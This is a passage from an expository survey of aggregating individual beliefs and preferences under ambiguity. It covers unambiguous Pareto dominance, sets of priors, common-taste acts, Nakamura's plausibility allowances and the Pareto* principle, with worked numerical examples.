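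People with a single prior are awkward for this theory. If Carol joins Ann and Bob in the first case and puts the probability of E at exactly 0.45, society must adopt 0.45 or ignore her. Danan and colleagues describe such people as forcing their "certitude" on society. The theorem applies whether or not Carol's certainty is justified. If society has already decided to count her, she could also gain influence over its beliefs by reporting a narrower range of probabilities than she really holds.

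When everyone has a single prior, the theorem reduces to Mongin's result, and society must adopt one individual's prior. The usual version of that result assumes that society has only one prior, whereas here this follows from the condition. The approach therefore does not help Bayesians who disagree. It makes aggregation easier only for people unsure enough that their sets of priors overlap.

### Why people with maxmin preferences no longer block aggregation

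Unambiguous Pareto dominance doesn't apply to Ann and Bob's shared preference for c over f, because each of them would do better under f if the probability of E were 0.5. Society can therefore give them equal weight and choose f, which never wastes the prize.

Danan and colleagues call agreements like Ann and Bob's "spurious hedging". The two want protection against opposite possibilities, but society values a win by either equally and so faces no ambiguity. When people share a set of priors, the restricted condition can't produce this conflict. Any agreement it covers holds at each prior in the set, so nobody is relying on one end of the range while someone else relies on the other.

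For maxmin preferences, the relevant priors are those in the person's set C, and the theorem applies without change. It extends to nearly all the standard models of ambiguity once the relevant priors are identified. In the Choquet model with two states, for instance, these priors assign E a probability between ν(E) and 1 − ν(not E). The range is 0.3 to 0.7 both for a cautious person with a capacity of 0.3 for E and for its complement, and for someone who likes ambiguity and has a capacity of 0.7 for each. The condition is the same for both people because it doesn't depend on their attitudes to ambiguity. In the smooth model, the relevant priors are those with positive weight and all averages of them, whatever the curvature of φ. This gives a positive result for a model in which Gajdos and colleagues had found the same conflict.

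### Preferences that society may override

A drawback of this condition is that society may reject an act that everyone prefers. The 2014 paper uses an example to support the condition, but the same example also shows what a critic would object to. A country can install an expensive defence against predators that will destroy its fish stocks if the water warms by 3 degrees or more. With less warming, the defence reduces the catch. The fishing and technology industries both think the rise could be anything from 2 to 4 degrees, and both judge by the worst case. Both want the defence, the technology industry to get the contract and the fishing industry to avoid losing all its fish.

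Danan and colleagues doubt that this agreement should bind the country. They point out that the fishing industry would change its mind if a neighbouring country had promised access to safe waters if warming became severe. But without such a promise, the industry's fear is an ordinary reason to want protection. People buy insurance for the same reason, and would often stop if someone else covered the loss. Because the defence looks worse under some of the industry's priors, society may refuse it even though both groups want it.

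The condition also excludes agreements in which nobody's interests conflict. Suppose everyone in a town wants a library, shares the range 0.3 to 0.7 for the probability of E, and has maxmin preferences. One plan delivers the library only if E occurs, and another delivers it with a known probability of 0.4. Everyone prefers the second plan, and they all evaluate the first with the same prior, 0.3, so their agreement is not spurious. The condition still allows society to adopt the single probability 0.5 for E and choose the first plan.

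The wider people's sets of priors are, the more of their preferences society may override. If everyone considers every distribution possible, a person unambiguously prefers f to g only if f is at least as good in every state. Society must then respect little more than unanimous preferences about outcomes, and may use any prior. This is essentially the ex post approach, and it likewise gives no guidance about society's beliefs. So if a theorem succeeds because people's sets overlap, it may succeed partly because wide sets leave society few preferences to respect.

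### Completing society's ranking

A society with several priors leaves some acts unranked, as in Levi's proposal for groups, but it still has to choose. Danan and colleagues show that an act is optimal, in the sense that society doesn't strictly prefer any available alternative, if it maximises expected utility under some prior in the interior of society's set. To select among the optimal acts, society can extend its unambiguous ranking to a complete one. If the extension is transitive and meets a mild continuity condition, it must value each act at

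V0(f) = α(f) × (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α(f)) × (highest expected utility of f),

where the lowest and highest are taken over society's priors, and α(f), between 0 and 1, measures caution. Suppose society's range for E is 0.4 to 0.5, and an act gives it a utility of 10 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. The act is worth 5 − α, so society prefers it to a certain 4.4 if α is below 0.6. Setting α to 1 for every act gives maxmin expected utility.

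The theorem does not tie this caution to anyone's attitude. The 2014 paper therefore adds an axiom that holds exactly when, for every act whose expected utility varies across society's priors, society's α lies within the range of its members' values of α for that act. In the library example, everyone's α is 1, so a society that kept the full range from 0.3 to 0.7 would have to be just as cautious and choose the known 40% chance. But the axiom still allows society to narrow its range to the single value 0.5 first, which leaves no ambiguity to be cautious about.

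### Acts on which tastes coincide

When people's sets of priors have no prior in common, unambiguous Pareto dominance forces society to exclude someone. Danan and colleagues therefore apply the condition in this case only to "common-taste acts", where everyone has the same preferences over all the outcomes of the two acts and over all lotteries between those outcomes. Two ways of trying to build a library qualify if everyone wants the library, but a plan that may give a prize to either Ann or Bob does not.

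Everyone must strictly rank at least one pair of constant acts in the same order, but their tastes no longer need to be independent. Society then satisfies the weaker condition if and only if both its utility function is a weighted sum of individual utility functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, and each of its priors is a weighted average of priors that individuals consider possible. The reason is the same as for linear pooling. When acts yield only two outcomes, and everyone ranks those outcomes in the same order, people in effect have identical tastes over those acts.

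Under the weaker condition, if Ann's and Bob's ranges are 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.7, society can give both of them weight and use any range within 0.1 to 0.7. It could settle on 0.4, which both have ruled out. If their ranges overlap, at 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.7, society can use any range within 0.2 to 0.7. This is much less guidance than the intersection theorem gives, which limits society to 0.4 to 0.5. The weaker condition also permits society to choose the fixed lottery over the split plan, although Ann and Bob both prefer the split plan under every prior they hold.

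The weaker condition requires society to follow slightly more agreements than its definition suggests. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* uses a thought experiment in which people exchange beliefs. Suppose that, by each person's tastes, f is at least as good as g under every prior in anybody's set. The paper shows that requiring society to follow such agreements leads to the same formulas as the common-taste condition, even though people's tastes may differ. Ann and Bob's preference for the split plan fails this test because, under Bob's priors, Ann's chance would be at most 0.45.

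In 2014, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong had already proposed one member of this family for people who each have a single prior. They suggested that society rank one policy above another only if it does better under every weighted average of individual priors. According to *Robust Social Planning* (2025), they were concerned that behavioural biases had distorted people's beliefs in different ways. A planner who can't tell whose beliefs are distorted keeps them all. This leaves many policies unranked. The theorem of Danan and colleagues also allows a smaller set, which gives a more complete ranking. Alon and Gayer's maxmin society uses sets from the same family.

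A stronger version of the common-taste condition deals with the library example. It requires society to follow people's actual preferences between common-taste acts, including those that come from aversion to ambiguity. Danan and colleagues show that if everyone, including society, has maxmin preferences, then however one prior is picked from each person's set, society's set must contain some weighted average of those priors. If the same prior is picked from every set, the only average is that prior, so society can't drop any prior that all its members hold. In the library example, society's range must be exactly 0.3 to 0.7, and it chooses the known chance, as everyone wants.

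### When some priors are more plausible than others

Bewley's model divides priors sharply into possible and impossible. Ann may instead find 0.5 the most plausible probability for E, 0.6 less plausible and 0.9 barely worth considering. Nakamura studies such people with a model in which a person finds f at least as good as g if

Σs p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σs p(s)u(g(s)) for every distribution p.

The allowance c(p) is the most that act f can fall short of g under p without ruling out a preference for f. At least one distribution must have an allowance of zero, and the distributions that do are the most plausible. The larger the allowance, the less seriously the person takes p. If every allowance is either zero or infinite, the model is the same as Bewley's.

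Nakamura assumes that tastes are independent and utilities are unbounded, and keeps the ordinary Pareto principle for this incomplete ranking. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum u0 = α1u1 + ... + αnun + β with no negative weights, and its allowances must satisfy

c0(p) ≥ αici(p) for every person i and every distribution p.

Since society's own allowance must be zero somewhere, that distribution must be among the most plausible for everyone with a positive weight.

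This is much stricter than requiring sets to overlap. Suppose Ann's allowance is 10(p − 0.5)² and Bob's is 10(p − 0.51)², where p is the probability of E. They take almost exactly the same view of the ambiguity, but they can't both count because no distribution gives both of them an allowance of zero.

Such a tiny difference matters because some acts have small stakes. Suppose society's most plausible probability is 0.505. An act changes Ann's utility by −0.0497 if E occurs and by +0.0503 if it doesn't, and affects nobody else. At her most plausible prior, 0.5, she expects to gain 0.0003. At some higher probabilities she expects to lose, but never more than her allowance. Ann therefore accepts the act, and everyone else is indifferent. At 0.505, where society makes no allowance, Ann's expected loss is 0.0002, so society can't accept the act if she has any weight. For stakes this small, Ann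 behaves much like a Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 and Bob like one with a prior of 0.51, so the original impossibility result applies again.

The result is exact, but the unanimous gains that society overrules here are very small for everyone. Someone who would excuse society for overruling trivial unanimous gains between Bayesians with nearly equal priors can excuse it here too. The model is also questionable as a standard for society because it allows intransitive rankings. Act f can fall short of g by a permitted amount, and g can fall short of h by a permitted amount, while f falls short of h by more than is permitted. Nakamura shows that these rankings are transitive only when they reduce to Bewley's. If society's ranking must be transitive, the Pareto principle holds if and only if society's priors lie among those that everyone who counts finds most plausible.

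The common-taste condition does not easily solve the problem either. In Bewley's model, one can rescale a utility function without changing the set of priors. In this model, the allowances are measured in units of utility, so beliefs and tastes are harder to separate, even on acts where tastes coincide. Nakamura leaves open whether some other reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would work.

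### Shared refusals to rank

Under the intersection theorem, society can be less uncertain than its members. If Ann and Bob both hesitate over a range of probabilities, society can adopt just one. The Pareto* principle, illustrated by the politicians' choice between a reform and the status quo, rules this out. When tastes are independent, society can give weight to two or more people under this principle only if they share a single prior.

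*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* also shows that society's set of priors must then include that shared prior or, if only one person counts, that person's whole set. These conditions, together with a weighted sum of utilities that has no negative weights, are both necessary and sufficient.

Pareto* enlarges society's set of priors, whereas unambiguous Pareto dominance shrinks it. When Ann hesitates over an act that concerns only her, Pareto* requires society to hesitate too, so society has to keep all her priors. If the two people's ranges are 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.7, society's range must contain 0.2 to 0.7 to satisfy Pareto* and lie within 0.4 to 0.5 to satisfy unambiguous Pareto dominance. Both conditions can hold if the two ranges are identical, but the politicians' example still rules out giving weight to both people unless the range is a single point. A society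 that satisfies both conditions must have exactly the same beliefs as the people to whom it gives weight.

Restricting Pareto* to common-taste acts again removes the conflict. Suppose a reform would gain Ann and Bob 30 each in state A and lose them 70 each in state B, so it breaks even when A has probability 0.7. Ann's probabilities for A range from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob's from 0.2 to 0.3. Neither finds the reform at least as good as the status quo, because Ann would expect to lose at 0.6 and Bob expects to lose under all his priors. Yet the common-taste condition of Danan and colleagues allows society to adopt 0.8 as its only probability for A and approve the reform. The restricted version of Pareto* prevents this by requiring society to hold at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

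In general, for every selection of one prior from each person's set, society's set must contain a weighted average of the selected priors. Respecting maxmin preferences between common-taste acts led to the same requirement. It implies that society's set contains every prior that all its members share. If everyone has the same set and both common-taste conditions hold, society must have that set too.

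Oddly, this means that society can adopt a single prior when its members disagree but not when they share the same doubts. With the separate ranges in the reform example, any probability from 0.3 to 0.6 is acceptable. But if Ann and Bob agree on the range 0.3 to 0.7, no single probability is acceptable, because society has to keep the whole range. Society can still have a complete ranking if it keeps the whole range and adds a rule for caution, but that ranking will no longer satisfy even the restricted version of Pareto*.

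### Undecided tastes

People can also hesitate because they are unsure what they want. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, from January 2026, applies Pareto* to lotteries with known probabilities. Each person has a closed, convex set of utility functions instead of a set of priors, and finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

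Pareto* does not lead to an impossibility here. The theorem requires two outcomes that every utility function of every person ranks in the same strict order. Pareto* then holds exactly when, however one utility function is chosen from each person, society's set contains, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the chosen functions with nonnegative weights, not all zero. The weights may vary with the choice.

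In the town example, suppose Ann now finds the hall as good as a chance of between 50% and 70% of getting the pool, with the library otherwise. Bob finds it as good as a chance of between 60% and 80% of getting the library, with the pool otherwise. Both would rather have any of the three than an empty site. If society always gives them equal weight and keeps a sum for every combination of their valuations, the hall is worth between 1.1 and 1.5, and the pool and the library are worth 1 each. The hall has the highest sum in every combination, so society can take account of all Ann's and Bob's doubts and still decide to build it.

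A 2015 theorem by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon shows that, under the ordinary Pareto principle in the same setting, each of society's utility functions must be a weighted sum of some selection. But society may discard any number of selections, and may even drop a function that everybody shares. Pareto* prevents this. If both principles hold and everyone has the same set of utility functions, society must have that set too, apart from changes of scale.

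Uncertainty about tastes differs from ambiguity because a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utility functions is another utility function, whichever ones they choose. But if they choose different priors, even from the same set, a weighted sum of their expected utilities is usually not the expected utility of anyone with a single prior. Residents deciding what to build will often be unsure of both their tastes and the soil, and neither theorem covers that combination.
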